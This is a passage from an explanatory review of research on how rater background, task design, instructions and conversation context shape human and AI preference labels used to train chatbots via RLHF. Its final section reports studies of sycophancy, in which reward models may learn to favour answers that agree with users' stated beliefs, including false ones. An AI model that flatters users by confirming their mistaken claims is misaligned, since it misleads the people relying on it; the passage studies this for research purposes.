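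Background does not necessarily explain them either. Many of these messages were greetings. Eight people sent "hello", received the same offer of help, and gave it scores ranging from 21 to 100. Religion and politics seem unlikely to explain that range. Some people may use the scale more generously than others, and the researchers called the overall differences in scores between demographic groups "very minor". The 6-point figure is also weak evidence of how consistent people are over time, because the identical answers were nearly always on the screen together.

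### Large differences within countries

PRISM's sample is small in most countries. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched the national population on age, gender, education and region. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or for help talking to one's mother. Each participant saw a random 20 of them, so differences in topic don't explain differences between groups of raters. For each prompt, participants chose between four answers in a language of their country.

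Most of the answers differed along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from emphasizing economic and physical security to emphasizing self-expression. Of the four answers to each prompt, two leaned towards opposite ends of a dimension, one was balanced, and one was a language model's default.

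These dimensions explain much of the variation between countries in surveys about God, abortion and national pride, but they did not do so in ratings of chatbot answers. The five countries had similar distributions, each centred near the balanced answer, with wide variation among people in the same country. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be because the prompts were everyday and non-political. A developer who adjusted a chatbot's answers to these prompts by country would miss most of the disagreement.

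Part of the variation within countries is probably chance. A person's position on each dimension is the average score of the answers they chose, and 20 prompts give only about seven choices per dimension. If people picked at random between the traditional answer (scored 0), the balanced one (0.5) and the secular one (1), their averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.15. About a quarter of them would land below 0.35 or above 0.65 despite having no consistent preference. The similarity between countries is easier to trust, because random choices average out over 3,000 people.

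The survey also exposed a problem with the usual way of collecting preferences, which is that raters can't reveal a preference for an answer they aren't shown. Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 language models and found that nearly all the answers in English leaned towards secular and self-expressive values. If someone who is grieving wants a reply that affirms their faith, but all four replies are secular, their choice will reflect something else, such as a preference about length. When four answers came from independent runs of one model, on average 15% of the sets contained a traditional one. Asking the model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%.

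Datasets built from ordinary model outputs, including PRISM, may therefore understate how much background matters. The five-country survey could overstate it, since the researchers picked answers that contrasted clearly. How often people disagree depends on the answers they have to choose between, so neither source gives a natural rate of disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues then used the more varied answers to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, and raters also wrote prompts of their own. This makes the dataset better suited than the others to separating differences in how people judge answers to the same prompt from differences in the topics they choose for their own prompts.

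### How much of a rating background explains

A real difference between group averages can be almost useless for predicting an individual's ratings. For the gender difference in toxicity ratings, suppose that women call outputs toxic 50% of the time and men 45%. In a pool with equal numbers of men and women, someone who guesses "not toxic" for every rating will be right 52.5% of the time. Knowing each rater's gender would not improve this accuracy, because "not toxic" is at least as good a guess as "toxic" for both men and women.

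Background explains little of the variance in raters' judgements in the regression by Ali and colleagues. In this model, ratings reflect an underlying judgement on a continuous scale, with a random variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. The gender coefficient for toxicity is 0.197, and a gap of that size between two equal groups adds a variance of 0.197²/4, or about 0.01. Gender therefore accounts for about 0.3% of the total, and for less once lasting differences between individuals are included. For sensitivity, where the ethnic difference was largest, all the recorded characteristics together account for only about 1% by the same calculation.

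Other datasets support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, found that demographic, social and behavioural characteristics explained less than 10% of the variance in several collections of subjective labels. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues built models that predict how each individual will label toxic content. Adding components for the individual's demographic groups did not significantly improve the predictions. The title refers to the mistake of inferring what a person thinks from the average of a group they belong to.

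Raters of the same gender, political leaning or race were far from sharing a single standard for toxicity. Ali and colleagues measured agreement within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Alpha was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, and 0.35 among White raters and 0.44 among Black raters. All of these scores are well below 0.67, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions from labels.

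Background may still matter even when agreement within a group is low. "Women" includes liberals and conservatives, and religion, class or personal experience may matter more than any trait recorded on the form. Carelessness and a rater's own inconsistency also lower alpha. But with agreement this low, a few members of a group can't be treated as representing all of it. A developer who replaced three random raters with one man, one woman and one non-binary person would have a panel more varied in gender but with nearly the same amount of disagreement.

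Some evidence suggests that groups barely differ even on average. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, gave 550 people dilemmas of the kind users bring to chatbots, such as whether a manager should admit to being afraid of layoffs. Ten people judged each of about 2,260 dilemmas, choosing between two courses of action. American and English raters both chose the more empathetic action 42% of the time. Across nationality, age and gender, and for empathy and three other traits, the largest gap was six percentage points, between people under 35, who chose the empathetic action more often, and those aged 45 to 54. This comparison leaves out a small number of ratings from people of other genders.

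These averages cover hundreds of dilemmas, so they could hide disagreements about particular ones. For example, the totals might match even if men favoured empathy at work and women favoured it at home. Averaging would also have hidden much of Sap and colleagues' toxicity result, since conservative raters were more lenient about some posts and harsher about others. The sample was mostly American and British, and participants chose what a person should do, which is not quite the same as judging an AI's answer. Still, the study is good evidence against broad claims that people of one nationality or gender want more empathetic or more cautious advice.

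A factor that explains little of the variance in ratings can still matter in training, because a reward model learns from averages. The gender coefficient of 0.197 is about as large as the score gap of 0.20 in the example of tired raters, which strong optimisation turned into something close to a rule. But the two are comparable only if the gender difference carries over from ratings of single outputs to choices between two. If men find every output slightly less toxic than women do, the difference disappears from the preference labels, just as a harsh marker's severity does.

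Differences between groups do more damage to a shared reward model when the groups rank outputs differently than when one group rates all outputs higher. The toxicity study found a difference in ranking. The regression by Ali and colleagues can't detect one because it estimates a single shift per group across all outputs. The models they trained on each group's ratings did show small differences, but the survey alone can't show how often two groups would prefer different answers. To measure that, researchers need many raters from each group to compare the same pairs of answers.

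### Experts and lay raters

These surveys mostly leave out expertise, which can affect ratings differently from age or gender because it changes what a rater can notice. When two people disagree about whether a joke is offensive, there may be no fact that settles the matter. But in the ibuprofen case, a patient who had failed to notice a wrong dose would probably agree with the doctor after learning of the error.

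Experts and ordinary users often agree on general questions. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, describes a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The researchers asked graduate students to judge a sample of the same comparisons carefully and check facts. Visitors agreed with these experts 72% to 83% of the time, not much less than the 79% to 90% agreement among the experts themselves. The graduate students differed from casual visitors in effort as well as knowledge, so expertise alone does not explain the gap.

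Differences between raters can be much larger in a specialised field. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), trained writers and AI models imitated the styles of 50 award-winning authors, and 159 expert and lay readers compared the passages without knowing who had written them. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing, while the lay readers were divided. A developer who collected preferences only from lay readers would have missed a weakness that was obvious to the experts.

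The gap between experts and lay readers disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works. Experts then preferred the AI's passages for both style and quality, and lay readers shifted in the same direction. How far the two groups disagree therefore depends on the model they are judging, and a comparison made with one generation of models may not hold for the next.

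## Experiments that change the rating task

Researchers can't randomly assign a rater's background, such as religion or medical training, so surveys leave doubt about what causes the differences they find. But they can randomly assign the question a rater answers, the screen it appears on and the explanation that comes with it. If randomly formed groups given different versions of the task judge the same outputs differently, by more than chance would produce, the task caused the difference. Most of these experiments use simpler material than chatbot answers, such as tweets, driving games and small sums of money.

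### One screen or several

Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements than when asked whether it should "allow" them. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested whether the design of a labelling task similarly affects training data for AI. They recruited 917 American crowdworkers to label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They gave all the workers the same definitions and examples but randomly assigned each worker to one of five layouts. Three workers labelled each tweet under each layout.

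| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

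Workers who saw both questions on one screen found the least of each category. They may have ticked one box and moved on when both applied, or seeing the two categories side by side may have led them to distinguish between them more sharply. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and Kern and colleagues regret not including a version with the buttons in reverse order. Workers who went through all their tweets twice found less of whichever category they looked for second. Tiredness or boredom could explain this, but the researchers didn't test for either.

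The evidence for some of the smaller gaps is weaker than the paper suggests. It reports a clearly significant difference of 1.4 points in the share of hate speech labels between the two orders of the two-screen layout. But each share is based on about 9,000 labels, and in a simple comparison of the two, the difference is only two standard errors. The gap of nearly seven points between the lowest and highest hate speech figures is much harder to attribute to chance.

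Kern and colleagues then trained a separate set of classifiers on the labels from each layout, using BERT, an older language model common in text classification. For offensive language, the four sets trained on split questions made similar predictions, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 to 0.90 between them. The classifiers trained on one-screen labels agreed with the others at only 0.68 to 0.75, so the layout had affected the classifiers' predictions. For hate speech, no layout produced classifiers that differed from the rest in this way.

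The results suggest that the layout mostly changed the point at which people call a tweet offensive, rather than the order of the tweets. Classifiers trained on labels from different layouts ranked a shared test set about equally well. The chance that a classifier scored a randomly chosen positive example above a negative one, a standard measure of ranking, ranged only from 0.85 to 0.87 for offensive language and from 0.79 to 0.81 for hate speech. This distinction matters for a reward model. If a layout makes everyone more lenient, a filter that blocks tweets above a fixed threshold would change, but the leniency would largely cancel out of comparisons between two outputs.

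The order of questions doesn't always affect people's answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they wanted from AI responses with how they rated actual responses. It randomised the order of its questions about importance, and an item's position changed its stated importance by at most 1.4 points, with no significant effect overall. People may have firmer views about what they value in general than about whether a particular insult counts as hate speech. Neither this check nor the layout experiment varied how long people had to answer, so evidence on time pressure has to come from accounts of paid rating work.

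### Scores and choices that contradict each other

A developer can ask raters to score each answer alone or to choose between two. If both formats measured the same preference, the answer with the higher score would also win the comparison. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested this with 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Thirteen crowdworkers scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and another thirteen chose between them or called them equal. Both groups were told to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, along with their own judgement.

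The two formats gave different results for 59% of the pairs. In most of these cases, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Ties were common in the scores because about 80% of answers received more than 4 out of 7. In 14% of all pairs, the answer with the higher score lost the comparison. These reversals made up about a third of the pairs for which both formats produced a winner. The formats matched on 41% of pairs, compared with about 33% if the same results had been shuffled at random.

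The human data can't show how much of this comes from the format, because different people gave the scores and the choices. Even when everyone made choices, a fourth rater agreed with the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. So two groups using the same format would also have contradicted each other often, but Bansal and colleagues didn't measure how often.

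The AI model GPT-3.5 provides a cleaner test because it judged about 42,000 pairs in both formats. Its scores and choices differed on 58% of pairs, and when neither was a tie, they favored different answers 38% of the time. However, the researchers recorded a tie whenever GPT-3.5 changed its choice after they swapped the order of the two answers, which happened on 47% of pairs. Much of the inconsistency therefore comes from the order of the answers. In a small follow-up, GPT-4's scores and choices differed on 50% of pairs.

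Bansal and colleagues suggest that people attend to different qualities when they score answers than when they choose between them. In one of their examples, workers who chose between two answers preferred the dense one and found the other dull, while workers who gave scores marked the dense answer down for being dense and not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, in which density raises scores and accuracy decides comparisons. So it isn't safe to conclude that either format generally favours detail.

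Contradictions were more common when the two answers were close in quality, but they can still matter because training can turn a narrow preference into a strong tendency. The format also affected how the trained models compared. Models trained on choices improved more than models trained on scores when people judged them by choices, but not when people judged them by scores.

### Teaching raters what "better" means

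*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) used a task with known right answers, unlike the layout and format experiments. Participants were taught the scoring rules of a simple driving game and then asked to compare short clips of a vehicle moving across a grid. Each move costs one point, a coin earns one and reaching the goal earns 50.

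Even with known rules, "better" can mean scoring more points within the clip or making better decisions. Suppose one vehicle spends three moves collecting two coins while driving away from the goal, and another spends three moves driving towards it. The first scores −1 within the clip and the second −3. But the first vehicle is now six squares further from the goal, so it will lose six more points on the way there. Its decisions are therefore four points worse overall. Most RLHF research on sequences of actions assumes that people judge by the points in the clip. If they actually judge by the decisions, the algorithm will learn the wrong rewards from their choices.

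The researchers tried to make people's choices fit the algorithm's assumption. They displayed each clip's points or a measure of its decisions, taught participants to calculate one of these quantities, or changed only the wording of the question. Control groups received none of this help. The last column of the table compares how often an algorithm trained on the choices learned to drive near-optimally. The researchers judged this from graphs rather than a formal test.

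| Change to the task | Standard encouraged | People with the change / without | Did choices move towards it? | Did learning improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number | Points in the clip | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Show the number | Quality of decisions | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach the standard | Points in the clip | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Teach the standard | Quality of decisions | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
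| Teach it in one game, rate another | Points in the clip | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, rate another | Quality of decisions | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Reword the question | Points in the clip | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Reword the question | Quality of decisions | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing participants the numbers had the intended effect, even though nobody told them to use the numbers. But a developer can't do this, because it requires knowing the rewards that the ratings are supposed to reveal. Teaching is more practical, and it strongly influenced choices when participants rated the game they had trained on. But teaching them to judge decisions had no measurable effect when they rated a new game. These participants reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to add up points, and the researchers suspect that the calculation tired them.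 There was also less room for improvement, because people without training already tended to judge by decisions.

The wording of the question had smaller effects. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices a little towards the points in the clip, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no significant difference.

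The researchers also tried rewording the question in a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. When chance is involved, the better decision doesn't always have the better outcome, as when someone wins a lottery they would have been wiser not to enter. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to focus people on where the vehicle ended up. It had no significant effect in that direction, but it significantly shifted their choices towards the quality of decisions. A developer who rewords a question therefore needs to test the new wording, since it may not have the intended effect.

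With nine or ten people in most groups, a few unusual participants could have influenced these results. The statistical tests also compared individual choices, many of which came from the same person, so the evidence is weaker than if the same number of choices had come from different people. The distinction between a clip and its consequences mostly disappears when raters judge single chatbot replies, but it could return when they judge long conversations or an AI agent's work over many steps. A rater would then have to decide whether to reward an agent for what it has finished so far or for leaving the project in a good state.

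Raters may also make assumptions about who will act on their advice. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, imagine a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if a rater rewards that choice and the trained system steers imperfectly, the car may go over the edge. In a study, the researchers changed people's preferences by changing their beliefs about what the system could do.

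Their theory implies that raters would be right to picture a perfect system if ratings were unlimited and error-free and the system could learn any behaviour. But when the set of comparisons is limited, the best labels are those that lead to the best system training can produce. Raters rarely have enough information to identify those labels, so the developer's instructions may have to supply it.

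### Raters who know they are training an AI

People hired to compare chatbot answers generally know what their judgements are for. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested whether such knowledge changes behaviour. The experiment used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Both get nothing if the offer is rejected, so accepting any offer above zero pays more than rejecting it, but people often reject offers they consider unfair.

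In the first experiment, 213 people each accepted or rejected 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would play against in a later session, and displayed a webcam icon as a reminder. This group rejected a larger share of offers of $3 or less than the control group did, but about the same share of higher offers.

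Participants might have rejected unfair offers so that the AI would later make them better ones. A second experiment therefore added a group who expected only other people to encounter the AI. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as the group who expected to encounter it themselves, and both groups did so more often than the control group. According to TRIADS, the Washington University institute that funded the work, the result was similar when participants believed that nobody in the study would encounter the AI.

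Participants gave up real money when they refused an offer, but very little. They received 5% of the amount from one randomly chosen round, so refusing a $3 offer could cost them at most 15 cents, and cost about 0.6 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people accept unfair offers more often when the stakes are higher. The experiment shows that people will pay something to influence an AI, but not how much they would pay.

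The change also persisted when participants who had trained an AI returned for another session in which their choices would no longer train one. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), which reports five experiments, attributes this to habit. If rating work has a similar effect, a rater's earlier assignments could influence later ones, even if the developer changed the instructions between projects.

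Participants' motives are less certain than the titles imply. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a WashU news article, reports that the researchers didn't ask participants for their reasons. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, said in the article that the task may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without much thought about the consequences.

Three later experiments support that reading. In Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, participants trained an AI to respond to offers instead of making them, and some participants would later make offers to it. Participants rejected low offers, although a calculating player would have accepted them, both to collect the money and to teach the AI to accept low offers in future.

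This need not be an error, because a person might accept $2 for themselves and still believe that an AI should learn to reject such a split. A developer who wants the AI to follow the rules people endorse might prefer answers from people who know they are training it, while one who wants to predict what people will do should prefer the control group's answers. RLHF often treats the rules people endorse and the way they behave as the same thing, but the experiments show that the two can differ even in a choice as simple as accepting or rejecting a few dollars.

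### How much vague criteria leave to the rater

Instructions to choose the more helpful or less harmful answer leave raters to decide what those words mean. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call this freedom "alignment discretion" in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* and compare it to a judge's freedom in applying the law. In their example, a user reports tiredness and trouble concentrating. One reply tells the user to see a doctor at once and mentions a possible brain tumour. Another says the user is surely healthy and should get some sleep. Raters who all value accuracy, referral to experts and reassurance can still choose different replies, because the criteria have no set order of priority.

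To measure this discretion, Buyl and colleagues compared raters' choices with a list of explicit principles. Raters have to use discretion when the relevant principles conflict or when none of them decides the matter. The researchers applied this test to two public safety datasets, Anthropic's hh-rlhf and PKU-SafeRLHF, and concluded that raters had too much discretion. Even when all the relevant principles favoured the same answer, raters frequently chose the other one.

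*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes these last cases differently. A rater who goes against every principle may have misread or ignored the principles, rather than used any freedom they allow. The rater may also have had a good reason that wasn't on the list. For example, a rater may reject a reply that satisfies all the listed principles because it misses the user's point. How arbitrary raters look therefore depends partly on how complete the researchers' list is.

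Because this study analysed existing labels, it can't show how much clearer criteria would reduce disagreement. Ranking the principles would settle some conflicts, but it might also force raters to choose an answer they consider worse. The study does show that reward models trained on human preferences can closely reproduce raters' unwritten priorities among the principles. Language models trained with RLHF didn't necessarily do so, and the priorities of off-the-shelf models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed significantly from those of the human raters. Developers therefore can't assume that a chatbot's priorities match those in its training labels, or that the labels follow the written guidelines.

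When an instruction is vague, the criterion a rater uses becomes part of the hidden context. A developer can avoid this by asking about safety and usefulness separately, so vague criteria are easier to fix than differences in raters' values, which remain no matter how clear the instructions are.

### Where raters agree, by kind of work

Raters should agree more when they can check a response against something other than their own judgment. For example, they can look up who is president of South Africa or run a program's tests. Kern and colleagues note that, in surveys, the wording and order of questions affect answers about opinions more than answers about facts. Bansal and colleagues expect their results to differ for mathematics and coding, since a step in a proof is correct or incorrect, but they didn't test this.

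The evidence on open-ended requests is mixed. The 62.7% agreement in Bansal's experiment came from ordinary crowdworkers who judged a mixture of everyday instructions. The graduate students who checked facts for Chatbot Arena agreed with one another more often. The studies differ in the raters' effort and knowledge and in the quality of the answers, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of fact-checking. But it suggests that agreement can rise above the low figures found with quick judgements.

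Raters can agree about creative work even though it has no correct answer to look up. The experts who compared imitations of famous authors largely agreed where lay readers were divided, so agreement about style can depend as much on the raters' training as on the task. For code, raters should agree about whether a program runs, but they may disagree about whether it is elegant or easy to maintain.

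Agreement is often low on value-laden questions, as it was for toxicity in the survey by Ali and colleagues. In the tweet data, the same people answered two such questions about the same material. Agreement between the majority labels from any two layouts, measured by alpha, was 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language but only 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. Calling a tweet hate speech also requires judging whether the insult targets a group, and people differ on when it does.

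These figures can't be used to rank the tasks, because percentage agreement and alpha are different measures and the studies used different raters. High agreement also doesn't prove that the ratings are good, since a panel of patients could all miss the same wrong dose.

### Whether AI judges escape these effects

Developers increasingly replace human raters with language models, which don't get tired and can apply the same instructions to millions of items. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) tested whether task design affects the models too. Seven language models labelled the same 3,000 tweets that Kern and colleagues had used. The researchers varied whether the model answered the two questions together or separately, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it also had to state its confidence. Each model labelled the tweets three times under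 each of the 12 designs.

When nothing changed between runs, the models were very consistent, with a median agreement of 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement fell to 0.76 when the design changed, and agreement with the majority of human raters was lower, at 0.54. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and design. Much of this range came from differences between models. On average, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of tweets as hate speech, and GPT-4o mini labelled 39.8%.

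Task design changed the models' labels more than it changed people's. Among the designs that didn't ask for confidence, the models' spread was 1.4 times the human spread for offensive language and 1.9 times for hate speech. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because half of these designs showed six tweets at once, which no human layout did. Showing six at once lowered the share of tweets labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average, so it may explain much of the difference between models and people for offensive language.

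The direction of the effects also differed between people and models, and among models. Asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points but raised the share that models called offensive by 2.7 points. Showing six tweets at once led three models to find more hate speech and four to find less. A developer therefore can't assume that a layout's effect on people will hold for an AI judge, or that its effect on one model will hold for another.

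The models' stated confidence matched how often a model agreed with itself much better than how often it agreed with a human rater, so it did not reveal the problem either. Asking the models for their confidence also raised the share of items they labeled offensive by 2.3 percentage points.

Running the same judge many times won't remove these effects, for the same reason that collecting more labels from tired raters doesn't help. With 3,000 tweets, the usual margin of error for the share of offensive ones would be plus or minus 1.5 percentage points. It grew to 12.8 points when it also accounted for the choice of model and design.

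Reiter and colleagues tested labels for single tweets, not choices between chatbot answers, and they didn't train any models on the results. They also left out Claude and Gemini, and kept the wording of the definitions fixed. Objective tasks may be less sensitive to prompt changes, since 2026 research they cite found that language models' robustness to such changes differs between questions of fact, belief and value. For judgements about offence or harm, however, an AI judge's consistency is no evidence that different but equally reasonable instructions would have produced the same labels.

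## Experiments that change the conversation a rater sees

The conversation around an answer can change how people judge it, even when the question and the screen stay the same. Researchers measure this by showing raters the same answer with more or less of that conversation.

Unlike the other two kinds of context, the conversation usually reaches the reward model. Information is missing mainly when raters see less of the conversation than the reward model does, or when users judge answers with knowledge they never typed. Raters see less when the developer showed them only part of the conversation or when they skipped the earlier messages.

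The ibuprofen case illustrates the first situation. Suppose the woman mentioned her kidney disease earlier, and 90% of raters who read the whole conversation choose answer B, which discusses the kidneys. Of raters who see only her last message, 30% choose B. If each group supplies half the labels, B wins 60% of them, so the reward model scores B only 0.41 higher than A, compared with 2.20 higher if every rater had read the whole conversation. If no rater had seen the earlier messages, A would score 0.85 higher. The reward model's input includes the kidney disease, but the model learns from the labels that the disease hardly matters.

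A developer can fix this by showing raters the missing text, but that won't help if the woman never mentioned her kidneys. The reward model would then receive the same text from her as from a healthy user who prefers A and would average their choices, as in the grant example.

### Showing none, part or all of the earlier conversation

*Context Does Matter* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024) used replies from 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Paid workers saw none, part or all of the earlier conversation and judged whether each recommendation was relevant to the request and how useful the reply was to the person who asked. Three workers answered each question about each reply.

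Workers who saw none of the earlier conversation gave more positive ratings, because they couldn't see when a reply had ignored something the user asked for. This rise wouldn't cancel out when comparing replies, since it favours those that ignored the conversation.

The workers' agreement with one another also changed. The table gives Cohen's kappa, where 1 again means perfect agreement and 0 means chance.

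| What workers saw besides the latest exchange | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part of the earlier conversation | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All of the earlier conversation | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| The user's request, restated by GPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Agreement on relevance rose steadily because the earlier messages describe what the user wanted. For usefulness, workers also saw the user's next message, which often showed whether the reply had helped but could conflict with the earlier messages. For example, the recommender might suggest a film the user had already mentioned, and the user might answer that they would watch it. A worker who had read the whole conversation could call that reply useless because it was repetitive, or useful because the user accepted it.

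Workers' usefulness labels also changed. Only 15% of replies got the same label with the whole conversation as without it. Picking at random among the three labels would have produced a match about a third of the time.

Workers agreed most on both questions when they were shown the user's first request, which also saved them from reading the whole conversation. A simple program found the request by searching for phrases such as "looking for". But Siro and colleagues point out that users in this dataset tend to keep one preference throughout. In the ibuprofen case, a rater who saw only the woman's first request could miss the kidney disease, and all the raters might then agree on the wrong answer. The study also had no ratings from the original users, so it can't show which version of the task produced the most accurate labels.

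With only 40 conversations, some of these differences could easily be due to chance. The kappa for a pair of workers would have a standard error of roughly 0.1, about the size of the drop in agreement on usefulness. The steady rise for relevance is somewhat more convincing, and the explanation for the drop is plausible, but both need a larger test.

In an earlier study, *Beyond Turing* (2019), people judging a system's reply also agreed much more when they could see the user's next message. A reward model never has this evidence, because it scores a reply before the user has responded. Labels based on users' reactions can still teach it which kinds of reply users tend to respond well to, but not how a particular user will react.

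Researchers studying online abuse had already tested the effect of earlier messages. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), one group of raters saw only a comment, while another also saw the discussion title and the comment it replied to. The second group labelled more comments toxic. Context may affect individual comments more than this overall difference suggests, since it can make one remark look worse and another look harmless. In preliminary tests, raters who were shown more of the discussion ignored it, so the researchers added a question that made them compare the comment with the one before it. Developers who show raters a long conversation can't assume that they have read it.

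The effect may be limited to a minority of posts. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) notes that adding context changed the combined label for only 12% of tweets in an existing dataset. Some changes were corrections, but in other cases the surrounding tweets seemed to have misled the raters. The same people had labelled the tweets twice, three months apart, so their inconsistency could also account for some changes.

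### Filling in what the user left out

Sometimes the conversation never contained the context needed to judge an answer. For example, a good answer to "Is coffee good for you?" depends on whether the user has high blood pressure. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used language models to invent such details for 1,881 questions from public test sets, then asked people to compare answers from pairs of models for a sample of the questions. In one condition, neither the models nor the raters had the details. In another, raters saw the details alongside the same answers. In a third, the models also received the details before answering.

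The table gives the percentage of questions on which the majority of human raters preferred each model. The rest were ties.

| Models compared | No details | Raters see details, same answers | Models and raters see details |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o – Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40 – 49 | 41 – 51 | 53 – 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet – Llama 3.1 405B | 59 – 38 | 46 – 36 | 56 – 24 |
| Gemma 2 27B – Jamba 1.5 Large | 39 – 54 | 37 – 50 | 49 – 34 |

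The paper's abstract says that context can reverse which model wins. For human raters, the winner changed only when the models also rewrote their answers, which shows that some models adapt to a user better than others. When the answers stayed the same, context did not change the winner in any comparison, although Claude's lead over Llama shrank from 21 points to 9. Each comparison covers fewer than 100 questions, so the experiment could have missed moderate changes.

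AI judges reacted more strongly, changing their preferred model in all three pairs when they saw the details, even though the answers were the same. The original lead was only 0.3 points in one pair, but about 14 and 16 points in the other two. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that AI judges check each detail systematically, while people are more inclined to call a tie when both answers are good enough.

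People also agreed slightly more when they saw the details, by 3 to 5 percentage points with the answers unchanged, but none of these increases was statistically significant. Raters cited style, tone or length less often when explaining their choices. However, raters who saw the details also had to check each answer against them before choosing. The experiment therefore changed the task as well as the conversation, and the checklist alone may have drawn attention away from style.

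### When the user has stated an opinion

When users state opinions in their messages, the same answer can confirm one user's belief and correct another's. Raters who reward agreement for its own sake will therefore prefer different answers to the same question, depending on the opinion the user stated.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for this tendency in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and how well an answer matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model estimated how much each feature affected raters' choices when the others were equal. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the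 strongest. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

They also wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception. Crowdworkers chose between a reply that explained the mistake and a persuasive reply that agreed with it. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The workers couldn't look anything up and weren't the users who held the false belief. The experiment therefore tested whether people can recognise a convincing falsehood, rather than whether they like replies that agree with them.

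A newer analysis finds weaker support for the idea that raters generally reward agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to judge whether users' claims were valid and how far each answer supported them. They subtracted the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one, so a positive number in the table means raters tended to prefer agreement.

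| User's claims | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate, such as when the user is right. They add that a reward model trained on such data could still learn to reward agreement more broadly, because it may not distinguish valid claims from invalid ones.

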